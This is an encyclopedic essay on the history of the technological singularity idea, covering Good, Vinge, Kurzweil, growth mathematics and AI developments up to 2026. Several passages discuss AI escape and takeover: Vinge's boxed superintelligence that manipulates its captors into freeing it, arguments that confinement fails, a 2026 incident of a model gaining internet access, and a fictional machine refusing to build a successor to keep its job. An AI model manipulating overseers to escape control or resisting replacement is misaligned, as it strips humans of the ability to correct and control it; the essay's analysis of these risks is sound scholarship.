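# The technological singularity: history of the idea and its part in AI risk research, public fear, ethics and conspiracy belief

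## What "the singularity" means

The technological singularity is a predicted point at which machines more intelligent than humans cause change too fast for people to foresee or control. The word has no single agreed meaning. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry defines it as "the point at which technological innovation radically transforms society", and especially as the point when artificial general intelligence (a machine that can do the full range of human intellectual work) outpaces human intelligence. These are two different events, since steam engines and vaccines transformed societies without intelligent machines.

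Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the risks of AI, tried to clear up confusion over the word in a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which supported his work. He identified three schools of thought, each with a fairly modest core claim and a much bolder strong claim.

### Three senses

Accelerating change is the sense most people associate with the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Technology helps people make more technology, so each period brings more change than the one before it, and anyone who expects the next thirty years to resemble the last thirty will underestimate the change. In the strong version, progress follows such smooth curves that forecasters can use them to predict when a given invention, including AI, will arrive. The usual example is Moore's law. Walsh (2016) writes in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* that the number of transistors on a chip has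 doubled every two years since 1975. The percentage growth rate stays the same, but each doubling adds more transistors than all the earlier doublings combined.

Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, used "the singularity" to mean a prediction horizon. Yudkowsky called this the "event horizon", after the boundary of a black hole, from inside which no light escapes. Human brains produced all past technology. Once something smarter does the inventing, people can no longer work out what it will invent, and on the strong version of the claim they can predict nothing about the world that follows. Yudkowsky illustrated this with Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. To know where Deep Blue will move next, you would have to play at its level. The example supports only a weaker claim, though. A stronger mind's steps are much harder for a weaker mind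 to predict than the result, so a spectator who can't guess any of Deep Blue's moves can still safely bet that it will beat an amateur.

One sense of "the singularity", which goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, is an intelligence explosion, in which a machine that is better than people at designing machines designs a better one, which then does the same. Researchers call this loop recursive self-improvement. In the strong version, each improvement leads on average to more than one further improvement of similar size, and the process grows like the chain reaction in a nuclear bomb until it meets physical limits. A machine can also improve itself without causing an intelligence explosion. If each improvement leads on average to only 0.9 further ones, the chain ends after about ten improvements in all.

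Any of these can happen without the others. Computer chips brought decades of accelerating change without a prediction horizon or an intelligence explosion, since forecasters could say with reasonable accuracy how many transistors the next chip would hold and human engineers remained in charge of the designs. Walsh, an AI researcher in Sydney, expected in 2016 that machines would surpass human intelligence within thirty or forty years, but thought that people might have to program much of it painfully themselves. There could well be a prediction horizon in that case, because something smarter than people would be shaping events, but there would be no self-improvement loop. An intelligence explosion could also occur without accelerating change beforehand, if technology stagnated for fifty years and then one laboratory found a missing piece, after which its machine started to redesign itself.

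Although the core claims support each other well enough, the strong claims tend to contradict each other, as Yudkowsky pointed out. For example, a forecaster might extend Moore's law to 2099 to predict what computers will do in that year. If machines overtake people before then, the forecaster is claiming to see past the prediction horizon. The forecaster is also assuming that chips will keep improving at the pace of human engineers, whereas in an intelligence explosion faster minds take over the engineering. It therefore matters which sense of the singularity a statement depends on. Dates mostly come from accelerating change, while the fear of losing control to a machine within days or months comes from the intelligence explosion, and evidence for one does not carry over to the other.

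### Growth that becomes infinite

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a quantity stops having a finite, well-defined value. Whether a growing quantity ever reaches such a point depends on how its growth rate changes with its size.

Suppose growth is in proportion to size, as with savings at a fixed rate of interest. If x is the amount, t is time and k is a constant, then

dx/dt = kx

and x grows exponentially. Every doubling takes the same time, about 0.69/k. With k = 1 and a starting value of 1, x is about 2.7 at t = 1 and about 22,000 at t = 10. It becomes enormous, but on any date you care to name it is still a finite number.

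Now let growth rise faster than size:

dx/dt = x², with x = 1 at t = 0

Here twice the amount means four times the growth. The easiest way to solve this is to follow the reciprocal, 1/x, which turns out to fall at a constant rate of 1 per unit of time. So 1/x = 1 − t, and therefore

x = 1/(1 − t)

The function 1/(1 − t) equals 10 at t = 0.9 and 100 at t = 0.99, and it has no finite value at t = 1. Mathematicians call this hyperbolic growth.

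You can get the same result without calculus. Going from 1 to 2 takes half a unit of time, from 2 to 4 a quarter, and from 4 to 8 an eighth, with each doubling taking half as long as the last. The running total goes ½, ¾, ⅞ and so on, getting as close to 1 as you like without reaching it. The endless series ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … adds up to exactly 1, so infinitely many doublings fit into one unit of time.

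Walsh notes that many believers in a technological singularity argue only for exponential growth, which has no singularity. He adds that the shape of the curve depends on the scale, since exponential growth becomes a straight line if you measure intelligence on a logarithmic scale. Hyperbolic growth still has a singularity on that scale, because the logarithm of x also goes to infinity at t = 1. Of the three senses, the intelligence explosion comes closest to the mathematics. If each generation of machines designs a successor twice as capable in half the time, capability grows hyperbolically.

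But the number of people or machines can't actually become infinite. A model that reaches infinity on a certain date must stop describing reality sometime before then, and its equation doesn't show when. The period covered by one well-known forecast of this kind has already ended.

### The forecast for 13 November 2026

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, who worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois, fitted such a curve to world population in *Doomsday* (*Science*, 1960). Population models of the time usually assumed that crowding slows growth, as it does for fruit flies in a milk bottle. The three proposed that a larger human population might instead have a higher growth rate, because people can communicate and join forces against nature. They estimated the strength of this effect from the data. In the best fit, growth was proportional to population to the power of 2.01,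 almost exactly the x² of the equation above.

They used 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and obtained

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t is the year. The bottom of the fraction reaches zero at 2026.87, which is 13 November 2026. The fit had a margin of error of five and a half years either way, so it could not really pick out a day. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, explains that the exact date was a joke, 13 November being von Foerster's birthday.

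In 1960, for example, there were 66.87 years left, and 66.87 to the power of 0.99 is about 64.1. Dividing 179 billion by 64.1 gives 2.79 billion people. The true figure was about 3 billion, an error of 7 per cent, which is also the typical error over the whole two thousand years. By the formula, each later doubling should take about half the remaining time, giving 5.6 billion people around 1993, 11 billion around 2010, 22 billion in 2018 and 45 billion by late 2022.

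The table compares the formula's results with actual world population. The population figures up to 1987 come from Our World in Data's *How has world population growth changed over time?* (2023), and the later ones are United Nations numbers from DataReportal's *Digital 2026*.

| Date | Formula | Estimated population |
|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 2.4 billion | 2.5 billion |
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | about 3 billion |
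| 1987 | 4.7 billion | 5 billion |
| November 2022 | 45 billion | 8 billion |
| October 2025 | about 165 billion | 8.25 billion |

For almost thirty years the forecast looked, if anything, too cautious. In 1987 the systems scientist Stuart Umpleby published "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" in *Science*. According to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026), the formula was more accurate in the 1970s and 1980s than many demographers' projections, and population fell behind it only from about 1993.

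Yet the pattern had broken much earlier. For the formula to hold, the yearly growth rate must equal 0.99 divided by the number of years left, so it has to keep rising, from about 1.6 per cent in 1963 to 2.5 per cent in 1987 and 25 per cent in late 2022. In Our World in Data's *Two centuries of rapid global population growth will come to an end* (2023), the real rate peaks at 2.3 per cent in 1963 and then declines to 0.9 per cent. Growth in the early 1960s was faster than the formula required, which put the total ahead of the curve, and that lead took three decades to disappear. This is probably why experts date the failure differently. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) places the start of the divergence in the 1960s, while Yakovenko, who looks at totals, sees the data leave the curve after 2000.

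The demographer Dalkhat Ediev explained the slowdown in October 2026, in the Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht* ("Why the world will not end on 13 November 2026 after all"). He said population had grown so fast mainly because fewer people, above all fewer children, were dying. Once child mortality was low, reducing it further could add little growth, and biology limits how many children a woman can bear. Then people chose to have fewer children. The average number per woman has fallen from four in the mid-1970s to about 2.2 now, according to dpa-AFX's *Die Weltbevölkerung wächst*. Von Foerster and his colleagues had written only that the population would become infinite if growth went on as before, not that they expected this to happen. They wanted a "peoplo-stat", a kind of thermostat to hold births level with deaths, which Ediev says humanity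 evidently already had built in.

The economist Javier Birchenall, whom the Austrian paper also quotes, finds nothing wrong with the mathematics. He thinks the mistake was to treat a passing phase of history as a universal law. To show how easy it is to make the same mistake in the other direction, he calculates that if the world's population shrank at Japan's present rate of 0.77 per cent a year, the planet would be empty on 5 May 3108. He extends the warning to AI forecasts, where current rates of progress may be real and important without leading to endless acceleration.

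That is a fair warning about extrapolation, but it doesn't refute the idea of a feedback loop. Ediev thinks the loop behind the population curve may well have been real, with more people producing more knowledge, which helped more people survive. The curve fits the record from 1600 to the mid-twentieth century very well. Yakovenko, with better data, finds hyperbolic growth only from about 1700, and attributes the change to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. So the loop, if there was one, ran for some centuries and multiplied the population several times over before one of its links failed. An intelligence explosion that did the same, and stopped well short of infinity, could still produce intelligence far beyond the human level.

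Replacing the curve is also difficult. Yakovenko's version stays finite, peaking in 2030 at 8.23 billion people. The United Nations count had already passed that in 2025, though he fitted his curve to World Bank figures, which are slightly lower. UN demographers expect the population to grow until the 2080s, reaching about 10.3 billion.

### Other terms

On 13 November 2026, researchers met in Vienna for a "Doomsday Conference". The agenda ranged from antibiotic resistance to superintelligent computers, according to the Hindustan Times article *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they’re wrong*. Such discussions use several words that people easily confuse.

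A superintelligence is a system far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Deep Blue could beat anyone at chess, but it does not qualify because it could do nothing else.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. A worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow would count, even if it killed no one. A war that killed half of all people would be a catastrophe, but not an existential one if the survivors could rebuild.

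Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to go beyond the limits of the human body and mind, for instance by stopping ageing or connecting brains to computers. A singularitarian believes that a singularity is coming and works to bring it about or make it go well. Someone can hold either view without the other. For example, a transhumanist may hope to live much longer without expecting a singularity.

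A conspiracy theory is a belief that a malicious group is secretly plotting to cause important events, for example that a hidden elite is building AI to enslave everyone else. The fear that an AI might escape its makers' control involves no plotters, so it is not a conspiracy theory, whether or not it is correct.

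## From von Neumann to Vinge, 1958 to 1993

Histories of the singularity usually start with a sentence from an obituary of John von Neumann, the Hungarian-born mathematician who founded the theory of games and worked on early computers. He died in February 1957, and his friend Stanislaw Ulam wrote the obituary, *John von Neumann* (1958), for the American Mathematical Society. In it, Ulam recalled a conversation with him about how technology and ways of life were changing ever faster. The changes seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs as people knew them could not continue.

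The words may not be von Neumann's. Ulam put quotation marks around the previous sentence, which he attributed to von Neumann, but not around this one. He didn't date the conversation or say which of the two men brought up the singularity. In a letter of 30 December to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, Ulam (1957) said that he had written the first draft hurriedly to meet a deadline, though he still had time to make changes. The passage doesn't mention computers. It comes just after von Neumann's worry that civilisation might stop valuing abstract science.

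In mathematics, "essential singularity" has an exact meaning. The curve 1/(1 − t) has a simpler kind of singularity, where it goes to infinity at t = 1. A function behaves much less regularly near an essential singularity. For example, e^(1/x) grows without limit as x approaches zero from above but shrinks toward zero as x approaches zero from below. If x can be a complex number, the function takes every value except zero infinitely often within any distance of x = 0, however small.

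Ulam may have meant the phrase loosely. But on the next page he described von Neumann's way of forecasting history as "a sort of analytic continuation", which is how mathematicians extend a function beyond the region where they know it. They can't continue a function through an essential singularity, so if Ulam had this in mind, his remark was about a prediction horizon, though he doesn't connect the two passages. Ulam says most of von Neumann's guesses about the Second World War were amazingly correct, but the new calamity von Neumann thought extremely likely soon afterwards never came.

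In a 2001 interview quoted by the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, Vernor Vinge agreed with von Neumann that progress could make the future unknowable. But he thought the fundamental reason was that technology would create something smarter than people, while von Neumann seemed to be thinking of ordinary progress. Vinge had written in 1993 that without superhuman minds, people would just have more technical riches than they could properly absorb.

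### Good's ultraintelligent machine

The idea of machines smarter than humans entered this history from Britain. In 1951 Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, said that once machines had begun to think, they would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) includes this in a timeline of early arguments about AI. I. J. Good had worked with Turing on German codes during the war, when the two were already discussing intelligent machines.

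*The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962) argued that if engineers could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, they could probably build one with that of a baby at many times the expense, and one with that of a baby Newton for a small percentage more. They would then educate the machine, teach it how it was made and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. After that, Good expected science to advance faster than it ever had. He guessed that this would happen in 1978. He wanted there to be only one such machine in the end, under United Nations control, in case several came into conflict. If the first two were American and Russian, he supposed that they would decide to join up.

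The version that everyone quotes is in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). It takes only a few lines:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
2. Designing machines is one of these intellectual activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
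4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

If you accept the definition, a first improvement follows fairly easily. People designed the machine, and it is far better than people at designing machines, so with the same resources it should be able to improve on their design, if improvement is possible.

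Good's claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow is a much larger step. It requires the improvements to continue without shrinking too quickly. If each gain were half the size of the last, every machine would still design a better one, as Good said, but ability would level off. Good gave no reason to think the gains would stay large enough, though later writers who made the argument tried to give one. He also didn't say how long each round of design and construction would take.

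Good also assumed that somebody could build the first machine. The computer scientist B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine with the intelligence of a man, since it was easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good replied, without offering a calculation, that if engineers could build such a machine, it was "fairly probable" that twice the money would buy an ultraintelligent one. In the 1962 essay he had considered that intelligence might have a ceiling, perhaps because a brain with too many neurons would be as hard to organise as an oversized company, but he thought it "odds on" that no ceiling existed. He also discussed a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it doesn't want to lose its job. He said such a machine could still improve itself bit by bit by acquiring new equipment.

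Good's argument depends on the machine being docile enough to tell people how to control it, but he never argued that it would be. The condition is odd, because the machine must be docile before people know how to make it so. Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, points out that people who quote the argument often leave this condition out. They also tend to omit the opening sentence of Good's paper, in which he says that the survival of man depends on building such a machine early.

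In 1965, Good expressed both hope and fear about an ultraintelligent machine. Somebody had estimated the economist John Maynard Keynes's value to the world at £100 billion, and Good put the machine's value at a million times that, or a "megakeynes". But he added that this value could be positive or negative, since the human race might become redundant.

Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, but no one did. His description of the machine was more accurate. He expected a very large artificial neural network, educated partly by positive and negative reinforcement and very good with language, which is a fair outline of the leading AI systems of the 2020s. He also thought that tiny radio transmitters might connect the neurons. Leslie Pendleton, his assistant for many years, told Barrat that Good later changed his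 mind about the intelligence explosion.

### Vinge and the stories he could not write

Vinge taught at San Diego State University and for many years wrote fiction mainly in the summers. He liked both "hard" science fiction, whose writers try to work out what science would allow, and stories about interstellar empires. The two conflicted because, as he told Jayme Lynn Blaschke in a 2003 interview, an interstellar empire now seemed likely to belong to a time after humans, which a human author would struggle to write about for human readers.

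Vinge first used "singularity" in his own sense in 1982, on a panel at the annual meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. He then wrote a column of about 900 words for the January 1983 issue of the magazine *Omni*. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, he calls the column his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". He wrote in it that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a transition as impenetrable as the centre of a black hole. He added that a science fiction writer who set a story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between, so that the world would still be intelligible.

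His novels get round the problem in several ways. In *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), the characters miss the singularity because they are travelling into the far future in a stasis field. They investigate a murder on an Earth that the rest of humanity has long since left behind, "like an abandoned playground", as SF Encyclopedia's *Vinge, Vernor* puts it.

Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992) changes the laws of physics. Its galaxy has four zones, each of which limits how intelligent a mind can be. Even ordinary intelligence is impossible at the core, Earth's region allows only limited AI, and minds at the outer edge become godlike, beyond what the story can depict. Vinge called the zones a "very tunable restriction on progress". The novel also depicts an AI disaster, in which scientists unknowingly wake a power that has slept for five billion years and that destroys millions of civilisations.

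### The NASA paper of 1993

Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, made the same case without the fiction, at a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center held with the Ohio Aerospace Institute. The abstract says that people will have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that shortly afterwards "the human era will be ended". He saw four routes:

- computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent
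- large computer networks which, together with their users, "wake up" as a single superhuman mind
- links between people and computers so close that you could reasonably call the users superhumanly intelligent
- biological improvements to the human intellect

Vinge thought that having several routes made the event more certain. But the three routes that involve computers all depend on better hardware, so they are not fully independent. In notes added in 2003 and reprinted in *Technological Singularity* (2013), Vinge said that the biological route also depends on better hardware indirectly.

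Vinge also based his dates on hardware. His friend Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been promising results within thirty years for the past thirty years, so Vinge gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if the event happened before 2005 or after 2030.

Vinge reported that experts at a 1992 workshop on thinking machines disagreed enormously about how far computers were behind the brain. A minority thought the largest machines were within a factor of a thousand. Most expected hardware to catch up in ten to forty years. Others suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people believed, in which case the gap could be a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubles every two years, a thousandfold gap closes in 20 years and a ten-billionfold gap in 66, so hardware would match the brain somewhere between about 2012 and 2058. Vinge's window was a reasonable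 choice from the middle of that range, but the evidence didn't rule out a much later date.

Vinge used evolution as an analogy for what would follow. Animals mostly adapt no faster than natural selection allows. Humans can run through "what if" scenarios in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge argued that minds able to do this even faster would be as far from the human past as humans are from the lower animals, and that they might build still more intelligent minds on a shorter time scale. His argument therefore includes both a prediction horizon and an intelligence explosion.

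Vinge listed signs that the singularity was approaching. Machines would take over higher and higher-level jobs, until only a small elite did really productive work. Radical ideas would also become commonplace sooner. When he began writing, an idea took decades to reach the wider culture, and by 1993 it seemed to take about eighteen months, although he admitted that he might just be losing his imagination with age. The singularity would probably surprise even the researchers, who would think they were only adjusting some parameters. A sign that it was not coming would be hardware performance leveling off in the early 2000s because people couldn't automate hardware design.

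### Why he thought nobody could contain it

Vinge disagreed with the engineer Eric Drexler, who had argued that people could confine superhuman machines, physically or with rules, and examine their results safely. Vinge compared such a machine to a person locked in a house with a narrow data link to masters who think a million times more slowly. For every year the prisoner spends planning, the masters get the equivalent of about half a minute of thought. Vinge argued that the prisoner would eventually give them "helpful advice" that happened to set the prisoner free.

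The example assumes that the masters will act on the advice. They could refuse, but then they would get little use from their prisoner. The prisoner is also only faster than its masters, which Vinge called "weak superhumanity". He thought that a better kind of mind would differ in more than speed. A dog's mind, run at high speed for a thousand years of dog life, might never have a human insight.

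Vinge's argument against built-in rules, such as the laws Isaac Asimov wrote for his fictional robots, was more economic. He thought rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly less capable, so competition would favour people who built machines without them. He expected competition to defeat legal bans too. Even if every government understood the threat and was "in deadly fear of it", work would continue, because a country that banned the technology would only ensure that someone else got it first. Both arguments depend on rivalry between people, so they could fail if the rivals managed to agree and to check on one another, a possibility Vinge doesn't discuss.

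He hoped for a while that amplifying human intelligence would be safer. It also looked much easier to him than building a mind from nothing, since evolution had already solved the hardest problems in humans. A person with a doctorate and a good workstation, he reckoned, could already get top marks on any written intelligence test. He suggested letting teams of people and computers into chess tournaments, treating the internet as a combined human and machine tool, and connecting computers to nerves. Even 100 bits a second would help stroke victims who otherwise had to pick words from menus. (Good had proposed human-machine chess teams too, as Vinge noticed when he reread the 1965 paper.)

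By the end of the paper, Vinge was no longer sure that amplifying human intelligence was safer than building AI. He worried that amplifying individuals could create a "sinister elite", and that millions of years of evolution have made humans treat competition as deadly. He thought a mind designed from scratch might be kinder than one shaped by "fang and talon".

Vinge wrote that a world of superhuman minds could be "pretty bad" for people. Physical extinction was one possibility, and perhaps not the most frightening. He asked readers to think of the ways people treat animals. Superhuman minds would still have uses for minds of human ability, and might build them into devices as components. Some of these minds might have a one-sided dedication that would put a person in a mental hospital today. Even in the best case, where people became superhuman themselves and lived almost for ever, a mind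 would have to keep growing to avoid repeating itself, and might end up with little fellow-feeling for the person it had once been.

Vinge expressed this fear in the paper that made the term popular, before later critics of the singularity did. He described himself as a technological optimist but said he would be more comfortable watching from a thousand years away than from twenty. He thought Good had seen the runaway clearly but had not pursued its worst consequences. In Vinge's view, a machine of the kind Good described would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

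In his 2003 notes, Vinge thought planning might help if the change was slow. A "soft takeoff" would last decades or more than a century and leave time for experiments. A "hard takeoff" would take a few hundred hours. The worst version he could imagine was an arms race between two states, with all human judgement surrendered in the last hours.

### If no singularity came

By then people had begun to tease him about the dates. In a 2004 talk, the science-fiction writer Bruce Sterling called the singularity an end-of-history notion that was "showing its age", according to a summary by the Long Now Foundation (2004). He said it was almost 2005 and the world was still intelligible.

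Vinge (2007) took up the question himself at the same foundation that February, in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*. He still thought a singularity was the most likely outcome short of catastrophe, and that the most plausible way for it to fail was that nobody would ever manage to write the software. In 2003 he had already called this the strongest argument against him, and had made up a half-joking law that the effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of the effectiveness of the hardware. Each doubling of the hardware would then add the same amount, so decades of exponential growth in chips would produce only slow, steady growth in what computers could do.

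In the scenario Vinge described in the talk, huge software projects fail so badly that no amount of money can hide it. Customers stop paying for faster chips that nobody can use properly, manufacturers slow down, and Moore's law ends before reaching any physical limit. Vinge called this the "Age of Failed Dreams" and imagined old programmers in retirement homes in 2040 asking where the singularity was.

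Vinge didn't find this future especially safe. In one scenario, nuclear confrontation returns and ends in a "bad afternoon" that eventually leads to extinction. In the best one, the "Golden Age", education brings a long peace and population settles at around 3 billion, according to the Long Now Foundation's summary of the evening, *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (2007). He found the "Wheel of Time" scenario, in which civilisation keeps collapsing and recovering, more plausible. His remedy was self-sufficient settlements away from Earth, and he wanted much cheaper launches to make them possible.

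Vinge was also less afraid of machines than he had been in 1993. He now doubted that they would exterminate people, because he expected them to be wise enough to keep humans as a backup. When someone asked how long machines would be clever enough to kill everyone but not yet wise enough not to, he said "about four hours."

### The window in December 2026

The thirty years in Vinge's abstract ended in 2023, and he died in March 2024. More than four-fifths of the window he predicted has passed without a singularity, and four years remain.

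In 2007 Vinge defined the singularity as the creation of minds that surpass humans in every intellectual and creative dimension. By that definition it has still not happened, although some company leaders said in 2026 that it had begun. Publicly known machines surpass humans in only some of these dimensions. Mathematicians had tried to prove the Riemann hypothesis since 1859, and a proof made with AI settled it in November 2026. In *TasteVal* (October 2026), Jaffe and Sherburn tested an ability close to the one Good's argument depends on. They had the AI model Claude Opus 5.5 choose experiments in AI research, and it used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best of 24 human experts on each task. In other work, such as forecasting, machines have only matched humans. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026) reports a statistical tie between the ten best forecasting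 programs and ten professional forecasters.

Forecasts for AI in 2030 differ. The evaluation group METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), estimates that public models succeed half the time at tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. That length doubles about every 3.6 months. If the trend held until the end of 2030, the length would reach well over a hundred years of full-time work, though such trends tend to break. The Forecasting Research Institute, in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), asked experts when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Their median answer, assuming it happens this century, was 2050, twenty years after the latest date Vinge expected. They answered in April and May, before the mathematical results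 of the autumn.

Vinge was right that hardware would keep improving. Software has not failed in the way he feared, since AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories. He seems to have been wrong about which route was easier, because machines got this far without close links to human brains, and biology has produced nothing comparable.

Vinge's doubts about confinement have become practical ones. In September 2026 OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for eleven days after a research model gained limited internet access. *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes the company's new precautions, including a system that can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The prisoner in Vinge's example thinks a million times faster than its captors, so 35 seconds would be more than a year to it, though no known model is that much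 faster than its makers.

There is also some early evidence on competition. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

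## Ray Kurzweil's curves and dates, 1999 to 2026

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor who worked on text and speech recognition and music synthesisers, began forecasting technology to time his own inventions. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) recalls realising in the 1970s that most inventions fail because they come at the wrong time, even when engineers can make them work. He started to model how quickly electronic parts improve so that he could design products around parts that did not exist yet.

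Kurzweil looked forward to the singularity, which Vinge had feared, and he gave single years for his predictions where Vinge had given a range. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) he predicted that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, in which judges question a machine and some people by text and try to tell which is which. In 2005 he predicted the singularity for 2045.

Kurzweil ended his first book, in the 1980s, at the point where machines overtake people, because he found it hard to imagine what came next. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) wrote that he had changed his mind, and that people can reason well enough to say meaningful things about life after the singularity. His version therefore mostly leaves out Vinge's prediction horizon. He expected people to live as long as they wanted and to have most of their experiences in virtual reality.

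*Enthusiasts and Skeptics Debate Artificial Intelligence* (2016) calls Vinge "deeply ambivalent" about this future and Kurzweil "only excited". That is a little unfair, since Kurzweil's 2005 book has a chapter on dangers, including existential risks. In public debates, he usually agreed with the computer scientist Bill Joy that the most dangerous technologies were feasible, but he did not agree that researchers should give them up.

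### The law of accelerating returns

Under Kurzweil's law, an evolutionary process speeds up because each stage provides better tools for making the next. He applies it to life on Earth and treats technology as a continuation of biological evolution. As a technology pays off, people also put more money into it, so the growth rate itself grows. Kurzweil calls this "double" exponential growth.

His best evidence is the price of computing. He plotted how much computing speed $1,000 would buy, adjusted for inflation, across 49 calculators and computers, starting with the machines used in the 1890 US census. They span five successive technologies: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits, the only one that Moore's law describes. By his figures, speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966,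 and every year by 2001.

He explained the trend with a small model. Computing power per dollar is proportional to what people know about building computers, and that knowledge grows in proportion to computing power. Together these give dx/dt = kx, which is ordinary exponential growth. If spending on computers also grows exponentially, at a rate r, the equation becomes

dx/dt = k·e^(rt)·x

and its solution is a double exponential. (The solution Kurzweil printed is wrong. It has t² in the exponent, which grows more slowly, but his equation does give the result he wanted.) Even a double exponential is finite on every date, as he accepts. He uses "singularity" as a metaphor for change so steep that it looks like a break in history, and his law is about accelerating change.

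Kurzweil also used the law to make his most quoted claim, that the twenty-first century will see roughly 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. He assumes that the rate doubles every decade. If you count each decade at the rate it ends on, the first brings 20 years of progress, the second 40 and the tenth 10,240, for a total of 20,460. If the rate rises continuously, the total is just under 15,000. But nobody has defined a year of progress. Kurzweil's unit here is the "paradigm shift", and unlike calculations per second, the number of paradigm shifts depends on who is counting.

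### From computing power to intelligence

To predict when AI would reach human level, Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing power. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second in each connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. On his 2001 curve, $1,000 would buy that much computing power around 2023. He said that even a large error in the estimate would move the date by only a few years. In his 2005 book he used 10¹⁶ calculations per second for a machine that reproduces what the brain does and 10¹⁹ for one that simulates the details of each neuron. The second figure is a thousand times the first, an increase that would take about a decade at one doubling a year.

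Kurzweil said hardware was "necessary but not sufficient". He thought the software would come mainly from reverse engineering the brain, which means scanning it, working out what each region does and copying the principles. He expected robots the size of blood cells to be scanning brains from the inside by 2030.

He thought the job was manageable because the brain's initial design has to fit into the human genome. The genome holds about 800 million bytes, and Kurzweil estimated that removing the repetition leaves only 30 to 100 million, less than Microsoft Word took up. The cerebellum contains more than half of the brain's neurons, but the genome encodes its basic wiring once and the pattern repeats billions of times. Researchers in Texas had already built a simulated cerebellum that learned to link a tone with a puff of air to the eye, much as people and rabbits do. The simulation had about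 10,000 neurons, so by Kurzweil's numbers the real cerebellum was several million times larger.

Kurzweil was sure that a machine that reached human level would go on to surpass it, because machines can copy what they learn. One of his companies spent years teaching a single computer to recognise speech. Anyone could then download the result in seconds, whereas every child has to learn a language from the beginning.

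### How he arrived at 2045

Kurzweil's 2045 date for the singularity comes from a short calculation about hardware. He puts the combined capacity of all living human brains at 10²⁶ calculations per second, based on ten billion brains at 10¹⁶ each.

| | Early 2030s | Mid-2040s |
|---|---|---|
| Calculations per second for $1,000 | 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ |
| World spending on computing per year | $1 trillion | $1 trillion |
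| New computing power per year | 10²⁶ | 10³⁵ |
| Compared with all human brains | equal | a billion times as much |

A trillion dollars is a billion times $1,000, which gives the third row. Kurzweil dated the singularity to 2045, when computing capacity would be a billion times human capacity, rather than to the early 2030s, when it would only match it. He thought matching human capacity would not expand intelligence profoundly enough.

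AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, reconstructs the same steps in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) and questions why the threshold should be a billion times the capacity of all humanity. If machines that matched humanity's capacity would not transform the world, it is unclear why a billion times that capacity would be the turning point. The group also notes that Kurzweil never compares how fast software and hardware progress, which leaves open whether the software would be ready in time.

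The 2045 date also depends on the double exponential, because yearly doubling would be too slow. Getting from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶ takes thirty doublings, which would have to come about every five months to fit between 2032 and 2045. At one a year, they would take until 2062. Kurzweil did give a higher figure of 10²⁰ for the early 2030s, using specialised chips and spare computers on the internet, but yearly doubling from there would still take until about 2052.

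Kurzweil expects a machine to reach the human level in 2029 and people to have merged with machines by 2045. Vinge had listed such a merger as only one of several routes to superhuman intelligence. In the 2030s, Kurzweil expects people to connect the upper layers of their brains to computers in the cloud, so that AI becomes an extension of them and not a competitor. That is the main reason he fears AI less than Vinge did. However, his timeline has human-level machines arriving some years before the connection, and during those years the machines would be separate from people and improving.

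Kurzweil thought superhuman intelligences would seem like "transcendent servants" to people who did not want to merge with machines. These intelligences would revere humans as their biological ancestors, and so would use a trivial part of their capacity to meet human needs. He assumed this reverence and gave no argument for it.

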